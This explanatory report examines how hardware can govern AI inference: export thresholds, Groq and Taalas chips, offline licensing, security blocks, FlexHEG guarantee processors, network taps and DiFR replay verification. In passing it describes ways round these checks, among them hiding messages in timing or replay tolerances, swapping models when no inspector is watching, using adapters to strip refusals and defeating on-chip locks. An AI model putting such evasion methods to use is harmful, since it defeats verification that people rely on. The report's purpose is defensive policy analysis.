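Groq rates the chip at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000. The same limit of 12 million TPP therefore has very different effects on different designs:

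| Chip | TPP | Memory per chip | Chips within 12 million TPP | Copies of a trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 757 | 94 |
| Nvidia H20, if BIS counted it | 2,368 | 96 GB | 5,067 | 316 |
| Groq's first chip | 6,000 | 0.23 GB | 2,000 | None |

The numbers of copies are based on 8-bit weights and complete servers of eight Nvidia chips. The 2,000 Groq chips would hold just 460 GB, less than half of the model. Later versions with more memory would hold more, but a limit on TPP will always heavily restrict a design that needs extra chips mainly for their memory.

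A limit on memory bandwidth would not cover Groq's design. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines total DRAM bandwidth as the bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM chips. This includes HBM and the memory on graphics cards but not SRAM on the processor, so a chip that reads its weights only from SRAM has a total DRAM bandwidth of zero. The definition also excludes the high-bandwidth flash that designers have proposed for personal computers with trillion-weight models.

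Groq's first chip is still above the TPP threshold of 4,800 because of its arithmetic capacity, but a designer could remove most of that capacity. Decode for a single user needs two operations for every one-byte weight, so 160 trillion operations per second would be enough to keep up with memory that delivers 80 terabytes per second. The TPP would then be 1,280, below the 1,600 that Cleary Trade Watch gives as the lowest TPP at which heading 3A090.a can apply. No such product seems to exist, and it would be slow with long prompts or many simultaneous users. Still, a control aimed at inference would have to count every kind of memory from which a chip reads weights. For SRAM, BIS would have to consider capacity as well as bandwidth, because ordinary processors also contain small amounts of very fast SRAM.

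### Whether Groq's design helps an inspector

Hundreds of Groq chips are easier to find than a single H100. If each Groq chip drew 240 watts, a plausible figure for such a card, 300 of them would use 72 kilowatts, about a hundred times as much as the H100. A trillion-weight model would need about 4,350 Groq chips and a megawatt, whereas eight H200s in one server could hold it. The Groq chip's design also reveals its purpose more clearly than the H20's does, because training needs far more memory than Groq's chips have.

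This helps only with deployers that aren't trying to conceal their deployments. A company might choose Groq's chips to give its customers fast answers, but someone who wanted to hide a deployment would choose the H200s.

The way Groq's chips schedule their work could be more useful. A GPU sets many details as it runs, such as which group of calculations goes first. Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chips, instead fixes in advance the clock cycle on which each chip makes each calculation and sends on each result. The same compiled program therefore always takes the same number of cycles.

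Groq's chips should make it easier to replay a computation, which means running it again to check the reported output. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other requests are in the batch, so an inspector has to accept small differences, and a dishonest operator might hide something within that tolerance. On Groq's chips the order stays the same, so a replay with the same program, inputs and random choices should match exactly. An inspector could also calculate how many tokens a cluster was able to produce in a day and ask the operator how any unaccounted-for cycles were used.

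Both advantages are inferences from the design, and there appears to be no published test of Groq's chips for verification. Determinism also doesn't show which program ran. An operator could keep a second compiled model for the hours when no inspector was checking, and it would run just as predictably.

### Taalas: a chip that is the model

In February 2026 Taalas presented a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The weights are part of the chip's physical structure, so the chip never has to load them from memory. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. With 8-bit weights, an H100's memory bandwidth would limit it to 3,350 GB/s ÷ 8 GB ≈ 419 tokens per second. Some of the speedup comes from storing the weights with fewer bits, which makes the model less accurate, but most comes from removing the memory bottleneck.

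With a model built into the chip, an inspector could identify the model from the part number. Nobody could quietly replace it with another model overnight, and the manufacturer's sales records would show how many copies existed and who had bought them. A thief could not copy the weights over a network and would instead need a chip and a laboratory that could read its structure layer by layer.

A model built into a chip is easy to identify because it can't be changed, but this also makes its mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the manufacturer sells 10,000 chips and a researcher then finds a prompt that gets the model to write working attacks on hospital software. A cloud company could retrain its model and replace every copy within days. The chip manufacturer could only ask owners to return their chips or to run a filter it supplied in front of the model, and an owner who wanted the attacks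 would do neither.

The model's behaviour can also be changed after the chip is made. Taalas lets customers load adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. The manufacturer could use an adapter to repair some faults, but an owner could use one to remove the model's refusals. The part number identifies the original model but not any adapter loaded onto it.

Existing chip thresholds are poorly suited to this design. Producing 17,000 tokens per second with 8 billion weights takes about 272 trillion operations per second. Counted at 8 bits, that gives a TPP of 2,176, below the H20's, although the chip's peak may be higher than this workload requires. The weights need no DRAM bandwidth. It is unclear how BIS would count a multiplication when one of the two numbers is built into the circuit.

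Checking at the factory is more promising. Every new model requires a new version of the chip, which Taalas says takes about two months to produce. A government could require a safety test before manufacture, while the model can still be changed. The November 2026 rule already makes factories responsible for checking who designs some chips. According to Holland & Knight, factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. The rule covers the designer and the chip's performance but not the model inside, so a safety test would need a new legal basis.

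Such a test would be of little use for now, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B. It would matter more for a frontier model. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, and it might be out of date before many customers had installed the chips.

### What these chips can attest

Specialised chips could make attestation simpler, but their makers have published little about it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence cannot attest the H20, which is a Hopper chip like the H100. Neither Groq nor Taalas appears to have publicly described a root of trust that a remote party could query.

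The large cloud companies have documented more about attestation for the chips they design themselves. Google verifies its chips remotely, as CNAS described. Amazon's attestation comes from Nitro, the security hardware in its servers, and covers the software of the virtual machine rather than the Inferentia or Trainium accelerator attached to it. As with Apple's private cloud, the company that designs the chip also runs the data centre, so its evidence is of little use to a regulator that suspects the company.

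A chip with a built-in model would be the simplest to attest. If Taalas put a secret key in each chip, a signed random number would prove that the original model was present, and only the adapter and the surrounding software would need a fingerprint. Attesting Groq's design would take more work, because each chip holds at most a third of a percent of a 70 GB model. A verifier would have to collect about 300 signed reports and check that the chips were connected in the right order.

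### The case for a separate control

Somala argues for restricting inference chips mainly because inference now helps developers build better models as well as serve users. Reasoning models improve their answers by generating more tokens, and developers train new models on text written by older ones. If AI agents take over part of AI research, a country with more inference capacity can run more of them at once. Controls designed around training would then fail to cover a growing part of the AI development they are meant to slow.

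He also expects the inference chips that China buys today to remain useful for years, because an accelerator one generation old may deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance. This is a good reason to act early, but it also limits what a new rule can achieve, since a rule passed now would not remove chips already in China. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia produced more than a million H20s in 2024 and that most of them probably went to China.

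Somala's argument about Chinese efficiency is weaker. He calculates that if export controls left China with a fifteenth of the hardware but its models were 30 times as efficient, it could run twice as much inference as the United States. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American developers can use them too. The advantage would last only if Chinese companies began to keep such discoveries secret, which Somala considers possible.

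China also has its own chips. Somala reports that DeepSeek got Huawei's Ascend 910C to 60% of the H100's inference performance. The Institute for Progress doubted in 2025 that Huawei could make enough of them, because it depended on a stockpile of parts for about a million chips. If that supply problem eases, a ban on American inference chips will help Huawei's sales more than it limits Chinese deployment.

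### Laptops, game cards and phones

Consumer devices are a more lasting problem for controlling inference through chips. Apple has sold its Mac Studio desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB when compressed to 4 bits per weight, so the computer can generate at most about 23 tokens per second (819 ÷ 35), which is faster than most people read. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so it can be much larger without being slower. One that used 32 billion weights at a time, or 16 GB, could generate at most about 51 tokens per second, provided the whole model fitted in memory.

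Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. It could run a 4-bit model with 32 billion weights at up to 112 tokens per second. On bandwidth alone, the card would exceed the congressional bills' limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, while the Mac with sixteen times the memory would fall below it. A phone with a bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second, which is typical of expensive phones, could run a 4-bit model with 4 billion weights at up to 30 tokens per second.

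These devices do far fewer operations per second than a data-centre chip, so they process long prompts slowly. If the Mac managed 30 trillion operations per second, it would need about 47 seconds to read the 10,000-token medical file, compared with less than a second on an H100. It also serves only one person, or perhaps one office. Anyone who wants to run 10,000 agents at once still needs a data centre or a very large number of these devices.

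Controls on inference chips are therefore useful but limited. Like the remote-access rule, they mainly restrict how many users or agents a deployer can serve, and Somala's argument about automated research depends on that number. An individual with the weights and a few thousand dollars can still run a capable model. Software easily shifts the advantage between the H20 and the H100, so a government would do better to add memory bandwidth and capacity to its general chip thresholds than to create a legal category for inference chips. Groq's and Taalas's designs, however, are unusual enough to need their own definitions.

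Limits on what a manufacturer may sell also intrude little on users' privacy, because nobody has to observe what a chip is doing. The main exceptions are conditions on the buyer, such as the list of remote users in the January 2026 rule. Extending monitoring to consumer devices would be far more intrusive. The law firm's employee could summarise the medical file on a computer under her desk without sending it to the deployer or a cloud company. To detect that use, a regulator would need software on her machine, next to her client's files, and on hundreds of millions of other machines whose owners have done nothing suspicious.

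## Chips that need a licence to run: offline licensing and guarantee processors

Sales limits can't control how a chip is used after delivery. If a shell company in Malaysia ships its H200s to Shenzhen, a location check can flag the move, but the chips keep working. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that slow down or stop unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. These designs are mainly meant to control large training runs, and they work less well for controlling the use of a finished model that fits in one server.

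### Buying computation by the licence

In 2024 RAND, an American policy research institute, described a scheme called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a meter that counts how much work the chip does, a licence that permits a certain amount of work, and a throttle that slows the chip when that amount runs out.

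The authority that issues licences signs each one with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which sits in memory that the owner cannot alter, so nobody else can write a valid licence. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number. The chip rejects licences for other chips and any serial number it has already passed, so an owner cannot use the same licence twice. The chip needs no permanent internet connection, because the owner can load the licence from a memory stick. According to Ansari, a chip in RAND's design falls to 1% of its computational performance without a valid licence.

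Intel already sells similar licences through its On Demand service, which customers buy to unlock extra functions on their processors. Those customers have little reason to spend millions on breaking the lock, but a smuggler with 10,000 accelerators might.

How long a licence lasts in deployment depends heavily on the unit it is measured in. Suppose a licence covers as many 8-bit operations as an H100 can perform in one day at peak speed. A training run that kept the arithmetic units fully busy would use it up in a day. A 70 GB model serving one user leaves those units idle more than 99% of the time, so the same licence would last about 295 days. A licence measured in clock cycles, the ticks that set the chip's pace, would last one day in both cases. O'Gara and colleagues report that James Petrie, who has designed several of these mechanisms, prefers clock cycles because they are easy to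 count and hard to falsify.

The throttle raises the same difficulty. If it cut only the arithmetic speed to 1% of normal, the H100 could still perform about 20 trillion operations per second, and a single conversation needs fewer than 7 trillion. The user would notice a delay only with long prompts. A 10,000-token medical file would take 70 seconds to process instead of 0.7, but the answer would then appear at normal speed. If the throttle also cut memory bandwidth to 1%, the model would write one token about every two seconds, and a 500-token summary would take 17 minutes.

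Offline licensing works better against a thief than against a dishonest owner. A Malaysian company, for example, could sell its chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, keep requesting licences for them and e-mail each licence to the buyer. The licensing authority would need a location check or an inspection to notice.

### Security blocks

A single meter also gives an attacker only one part to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock over the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data.

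Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Every operation then lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops working, and the chip no longer computes correctly. Petrie designed the chip to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room.

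Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus a small allowance for the rest, Petrie arrives at 40,000 transistors per block:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip, assuming area is proportional to transistor count. Petrie concedes that so many blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop an honest owner's chip from working. These problems may matter more than the area the blocks take up.

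To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie wants to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and unlocking that many would take over 50 million precise alterations. Unlocking the eight H200s that can serve a trillion-weight model would take about 40,000. That is still a daunting amount of laboratory work, but a government that badly wanted one unlicensed server might attempt it.

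The licence requests could also be used to leak data from the data centre. Petrie puts them at about 10 kilobytes and expects some operators to worry about leaks, especially those that keep their machines off the internet. With 10,000 blocks and 16 bytes per random number, a request would be 160 kilobytes, four times the size of the medical file. Well-encrypted data look like random numbers, so the owner could not tell which the chip was sending. One of Petrie's variants would largely solve this by replacing the random number with the block's own number and a counter, which the owner can predict and check, although he proposes it because random-number generators are hard to verify.

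### A processor that checks the rules

A security block checks only whether a licence is valid. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device called a FlexHEG that could also check what the accelerator is about to do. The accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that enters or leaves.

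When a deployer loads a model, the guarantee processor could compute the fingerprint of the weights and compare it with a list of approved models. It could also check for a valid licence and a required safety filter, and only then pass the data to the accelerator. A FlexHEG could stop a model from running without the filter, whereas an ordinary attested enclosure only lets an outsider find out that the filter is missing.

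The chip needs an enclosure because its owner may be the attacker. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that deletes the chip's secret keys. In a stricter version, opening it also blows tiny fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. CNAS (2024) had outlined a simpler design, in which a security module blocks a chip if its firmware is out of date or if it lacks an operating licence that the rules require.

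The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Governments would value the second requirement because they cannot predict which rules they will need, but it also means a buyer cannot know which rules the chip will enforce in five years.

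Ansari points out that nobody has published how much an accelerator slows down when all its traffic passes through another processor. The slowdown may be small for inference. Petrie and colleagues allow several accelerators to share one enclosure. If eight H200s shared one, the fast links between them would stay inside it, and the guarantee processor would have to handle little more than prompts and answers once the weights had loaded. But the enclosure would have to let out 5.6 kilowatts of heat without leaving an opening for tampering, and O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the existing research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards.

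### Why limits on fast links spare inference

RAND also proposed a "fixed set" restriction, which limits communication between chips without slowing the chips themselves. The manufacturer groups chips into a pod, and each chip exchanges data at full speed only with others in the same pod. Ansari describes one version, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, that would keep communication outside the pod below 1 GB per second.

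This limit would hardly affect eight H200s running a trillion-weight model. Serving 64 conversations, they generate about 2,200 tokens per second, which at four bytes per token is less than 9 kilobytes per second. That is under a hundred-thousandth of what the limit allows.

In a large training run, by contrast, many groups of chips work on different data and regularly combine their changes to the weights. For a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, these changes amount to 2,000 GB, which would take 33 minutes to leave a pod. Even if each pod were large enough to train a whole copy of the model, 100,000 such exchanges would take more than six years.

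Newer training methods weaken the restriction. If the pods could work alone for 500 steps between exchanges, the six years would shrink to less than five days. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Chips in large clusters also fail often, and a pod that accepts only its original members cannot take a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also consider a cap on how many chips may connect, which a regulator could raise or lower.

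They present it as an advantage that such limits still allow small clusters to run inference, and it is one for a regulator worried only about training. But a fixed set does almost nothing to control deployment, because a company with a thousand pods can run a thousand copies of its model.

### What a rule about purpose would need

Licences can limit how much an AI system is used, but they give much less control over what its answers contain. A government that allowed a company only enough computation for a million answers a day could keep it from serving a whole country, or from running 100,000 agents at once.

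Suppose the law firm's employee sends a model with 70 billion weights a 1,000-token extract from the medical file and gets a 500-token summary. A hacker sends the same model a 1,000-token prompt about a hospital's password system and gets 500 tokens of attack code. Each request uses 1,500 tokens at about 140 billion operations per token, or about 210 trillion operations, so the meter records the same amount for both.

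A guarantee processor has more to go on, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot settle the matter either. If someone uses a model to look for weaknesses in a computer system, nothing in the computation reveals whether that person wants to repair them or exploit them. The more closely a rule concerns purpose, the more information it needs:

| Rule | Information it needs | What that could expose |
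|---|---|---|
| A maximum amount of computing | A count of cycles, operations or memory transfers | How busy the owner is |
| Approved models only | A fingerprint of the weights | Which model runs on which chips |
| No model without a safety filter | A fingerprint of the surrounding software | Little about users, if outsiders can inspect the filter |
| No help with attacks on computers | Readable prompts and answers | Everything users type, including the medical file |
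| No such help without the target's permission | Also the user's identity and proof of permission | The user's clients and their security problems |

Even the simplest licensing rule reveals something about how much computation an owner uses, because heavier users have to renew more often. Larger licences would hide this pattern better, but they would also let a thief run stolen chips for longer.

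Approving models by fingerprint creates work for honest users. A law firm that adapted an open-weight model to its own documents would change the model's fingerprint and have to register the adapted model. Petrie mentions licences for specific weights, but only as future work.

Software inside the enclosure could apply a rule about content without showing the prompts to anyone. But if it wrongly refused a security company that was testing a hospital, the company could appeal only by naming the hospital. A hacker could forge a letter of permission, so the hospital would have to confirm that it had given permission. The authority would then have a list of hospitals that were worried about their security, which is valuable to an attacker.

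Under the original FlexHEG idea, owners would have had much more privacy. The device would enforce its rules by itself, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions, because nobody could trust a new device without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations.

### Years away from production

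In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches and FlexHEG among the mechanisms that still need research. He cited an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies began in January 2027, such chips would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. The stock of chips without a lock would keep growing until then.

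He also cites a review that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported on an effort to build a FlexHEG demonstrator from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but they did not intend the demonstrator to meet all their security requirements. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated offline licensing, security blocks or FlexHEG on a data-centre accelerator.

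A firmware update could bring a weaker lock to existing chips sooner. Petrie has proposed such an update and calls it the fastest way to deploy an off-switch backed by hardware. But a skilled attacker with physical access might need to defeat only one mechanism on each chip. Either approach depends on chip companies' cooperation, and the largest of them opposes kill switches.

### The dispute over kill switches

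Supporters want chips to enforce rules automatically because punishment sometimes fails to deter. Petrie and colleagues give the examples of terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. They also argue that a chip that prevents violations reduces the need for intrusive monitoring. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* favours guarantee processors because software checks without a basis in hardware are easy to defeat.

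There is also a commercial case for such controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments confident in them might restrict fewer exports. Locked chips could therefore appeal to a Malaysian company that now needs a US licence to import advanced chips, but a French company that can already buy ordinary chips would gain nothing from them.

*U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues against offline licensing. Castro gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and later sells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could make the chips useless by withholding new licences. They could also do this if the Indian company kept the chips, and Castro expects even close allies to find that hard to accept. He notes that American officials worry that China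 could remotely disable cars and port cranes in the United States. He also expects the controls to raise costs and make American chips less competitive.

The security argument for Nvidia's rejection of kill switches is that a mechanism for stopping chips gives criminals and hostile states something to attack. Its strength depends on the design. Someone who stole the authority's key to Petrie's security blocks could unlock smuggled chips but could not switch off anyone else's, because the blocks accept no "off" command. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or keep new licences from arriving, and Petrie proposes to counter this with backup keys in several places and licences that last for days. FlexHEG is more exposed, because Petrie and colleagues suggest that its chips could require new firmware every few months. Anyone who controlled the signing keys could then send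 out an update that stopped them all.

Licensing is in effect a kill switch, because a data centre that stops receiving licences loses the use of its chips, just as it would if it received an "off" command. It is not a back door in the usual sense, since the owner would know about it and could study the design.

The Chip Security Act mostly avoids this dispute because it does not require a kill switch. As introduced, it required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives export certificates and location checks as examples of these mechanisms. Licensing would most likely enter American policy through the study of further safeguards in the House committee's version of the bill.

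### Sharing the key among governments

Petrie and colleagues would address the fear of American control by dividing the power to sign among several governments. Each would hold a key, and the chip would accept new rules or licences only with enough signatures. If five governments held keys and three had to sign, no government could authorise anything alone, and the chips would stop only if at least three refused. With n governments and k required signatures, blocking a licence takes n − k + 1 refusals.

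Under this formula, any one government could shut down everybody's chips if all five had to sign. If one signature were enough, each government could authorise whatever it liked, and none could shut anything down alone. The number of keys is also a poor measure of how independent the governments are. If the United States and two close allies held three of the five keys, China would have good reason to regard the arrangement as American-controlled.

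Nobody has built such a system for AI chips. Ansari lists basic open questions, including who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them doesn't respond. Petrie and colleagues concede that states that can manufacture advanced chips could gradually leave the arrangement by making chips without a guarantee processor.

To further protect owners against abuse, every chip could permanently let them return to a minimal set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size. A hospital whose government had fallen out with the other key-holders could then keep using a model on a single server, but so could a group of hackers.

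## Network taps and replay: checking a data centre's declared work from its traffic

A treaty partner that doesn't trust the chips in another country's data centre could monitor the cables there. The operator would declare what work its machines do, and inspectors would compare the declaration with a record of all data entering and leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment for making that record, called the Secure Gateway Device. Its main components are network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable. The device is still a design and needs practical tests, although most of its parts resemble equipment already in use.

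### From the medical file to a fingerprint

Suppose two rival states agree that their large data centres will run only models that have passed a safety test. The law firm's chatbot runs in one of these centres, which has 100,000 accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues would put the gateway device just behind the front-end server that decrypts the employee's request, before the internal network carries the request to one of the machines. Every request and answer would pass through the device as plain text.

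The device would first overwrite packet metadata that a sender can choose freely and release the packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise use the metadata or timing to hide messages in ordinary traffic. It would then hash the contents of each group of packets and send the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The request and the answer would continue to their destinations.

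Once the verifier has the hash of a text, the operator cannot present a different text as the original, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text.

The design also avoids a problem with attestation, where one side has to trust a chip that the other may have tampered with. The operator might fear that the verifier's hashing equipment secretly sends out customers' prompts. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts some of the light into a second fibre, would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator knows the original text, so it could calculate the expected hashes and notice anything extra. The verifier would also use splitters to check the operator's equipment. Each side therefore relies on the passive splitters and its own electronics.

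### How a verifier could guess the text

Hashes hide their contents only if each one covers enough text. Chatbots usually send an answer to the screen one token at a time. If the device hashed every token separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary in advance, then look up every word of the employee's summary. Exact timestamps in the packets would make this harder, but future services might leave them out.

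Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a text must be to keep someone from recovering it from its hash by trying every possible version. A Bitcoin-mining chip could compute about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, a text of n tokens has 1,000ⁿ possible versions, so the chip could try every version of a text just under seven tokens long. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or computing one hash for every 100 packets.

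Even then, the verifier could estimate the centre's traffic by counting the hashes. This would show a foreign government how busy the operator is, though it would reveal nothing about the law firm's client.

### Challenging a sample

Later, the verifier picks one of the stored hashes at random and demands the matching data. The operator looks up which packets the hash covers. A hash of 150 one-token packets, for example, might cover all 120 tokens of one answer and the first 30 of another. The operator sends both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, a separate computing cluster that the verifier trusts but cannot remove the data from.

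The facility checks that the texts produce the right hash, then replays the work by running the declared model on the same prompts. A further test determines whether the work complied with the agreement. The verifier learns the result without reading the medical file.

Most records never need checking. If a fraction p of them is false, a random challenge misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, and k challenges all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

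probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

In a large centre, however, 0.1% is a lot of work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens per second and the whole centre produces 200 million. A thousandth of that is 200,000 tokens per second, about what 94 H200 servers could produce, which is as many as fit below the US threshold for remote access. A single H200 server holding 64 conversations produces about 2,200 tokens per second, or 0.0011% of the total. The same 3,200 challenges would have only a 3.5% chance of detecting its output, and the verifier would need about 290,000 challenges to raise that chance to 96%.

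At 150 tokens each, the 290,000 challenges cover 44 million tokens of output, which the centre produces in about a fifth of a second. Processing the prompts would add to the work, but a fairly small facility could still do it.

The formula also assumes that the facility recognises every false record it examines. If it recognised only half of them, the chance that 3,200 challenges would catch at least one would fall from 96% to 80%. Replay could also raise false alarms: if one honest record in 10,000 failed the test, an honest operator would have a 27% chance of at least one failure in 3,200 challenges.

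### What the equipment would cost

Cankaya and colleagues base their storage estimate on the least efficient case, in which every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. The centre would send 40 gigabytes per second, and the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of a data centre of that size. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes for the hashes.

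These figures cover only the drives for one copy of the data, not the servers or electricity to run them. But the operator could store just the tokens and reconstruct the packaging when needed, and the device could compute one hash for many packets. Such changes could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts adding comparatively little. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, already uses dozens of taps to record trades precisely, in a market where some traders try to hide what they are doing. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/8,000 of what the data centre would need, but other researchers have rewritten network traffic in hardware at 100 gigabits per second.

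### Why replay is hard

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with all deliberate randomness turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times under these conditions and produced 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding, because its effect depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order can change with the chip, the software and the batch. The differences rarely matter, but when two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

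Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates these differences. In its main version, Token-DiFR, the verifier feeds the prompt and the operator's answer into the model together and calculates which token the model would have chosen at each position. Because the model doesn't have to generate a new answer, it can process the whole text at once, as in prefill. In practice, this is often three to five times as fast as generating the original answer.

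The verifier also needs the operator's random numbers. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but a computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Each candidate token gets a total, and the model chooses the token with the highest one:

total = model's score + temperature × random number

The temperature is a setting that controls how much chance influences the choice. The verifier calculates the same totals and measures how far the operator's token falls short:

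gap = highest total − total of the operator's token

Suppose "stable" has the highest total, 12.31, but the operator's answer contains "unchanged", which has a total of 12.30. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but hardly a gap of 3. The verifier limits the influence of extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

### What DiFR detected

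The team compared nine setups for each of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B), with about a million output tokens per setup. Some setups were faithful runs of the model on different chips or software. Others contained a deliberate fault, such as weights compressed to 4 bits, which a provider might use to save money while charging for the full model.

With the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR needed at most 300 tokens to tell 4-bit weights from the real ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Storing the key-value cache at lower precision was a subtler fault that typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

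The results were weaker when honest runs came from different hardware. When the team combined honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on Nvidia's A100 and H200, the standard test could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider. An American verifier replaying work from Huawei's chips might face larger differences than any in these tests.

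DiFR also fits the sampling formula imperfectly, because the formula treats each challenge as a complete test and 150 tokens may be too few to expose a compressed model. Averaging over many challenges would reveal compression applied to every request, but probably not compression applied to only 0.1% of them, because nearly all the answers in the average would come from the declared model. An undeclared model with quite different outputs should be much easier to detect, and the verifier could demand complete answers instead of fragments.

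A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs only two output tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The operator records a short summary of the model's internal numbers along with each answer, and the verifier compares it with one it computes itself. However, a matching summary does not prove that the model generated the answer. An operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and record a valid summary.

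Both versions require the model's weights. A company can check its own service, and anybody can check an open-weight model, but the law firm could not check a closed one. Under a treaty, the operator would have to bring the weights, its most valuable secret, into the secure facility. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that customers check proprietary models by replaying blocks of the computation inside a TEE, which keeps the weights hidden. They would check the results both against recorded hashes and within a numerical tolerance. This helps if the customer trusts the TEE, which is hard to do when the operator being checked owns the hardware.

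### Exact replay and other people's prompts

Operators could remove the need for a tolerance by making their services exactly repeatable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists six obstacles to exact replay and concludes that each has a relatively straightforward remedy. For example, calculating with whole numbers avoids most of the rounding.

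One of the remedies reduces other users' privacy. In some mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in a batch influence which part of the model handles a token, so the verifier has to replay the whole batch. If the employee's request shared a batch with 63 strangers' requests, checking it would bring all their prompts into the facility. Software whose results do not depend on the batch would avoid this. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published such software with its V4 model in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

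Exact replay would also make it harder for a dishonest operator to hide messages in the small variations that a tolerant test accepts. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 megabits per second through these variations. Cankaya and colleagues consider this leak by far the largest remaining gap in their design.

### Taps among six layers of verification

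Baker and colleagues consider agreements about large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for several months. A verifier would have to confirm that the declared work is accurate and complies with the rules, and that no undeclared work takes place in known data centres or hidden ones. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | What the verifier examines | Main weakness |
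|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of each chip's work | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with replay | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep silent |
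| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie successfully |
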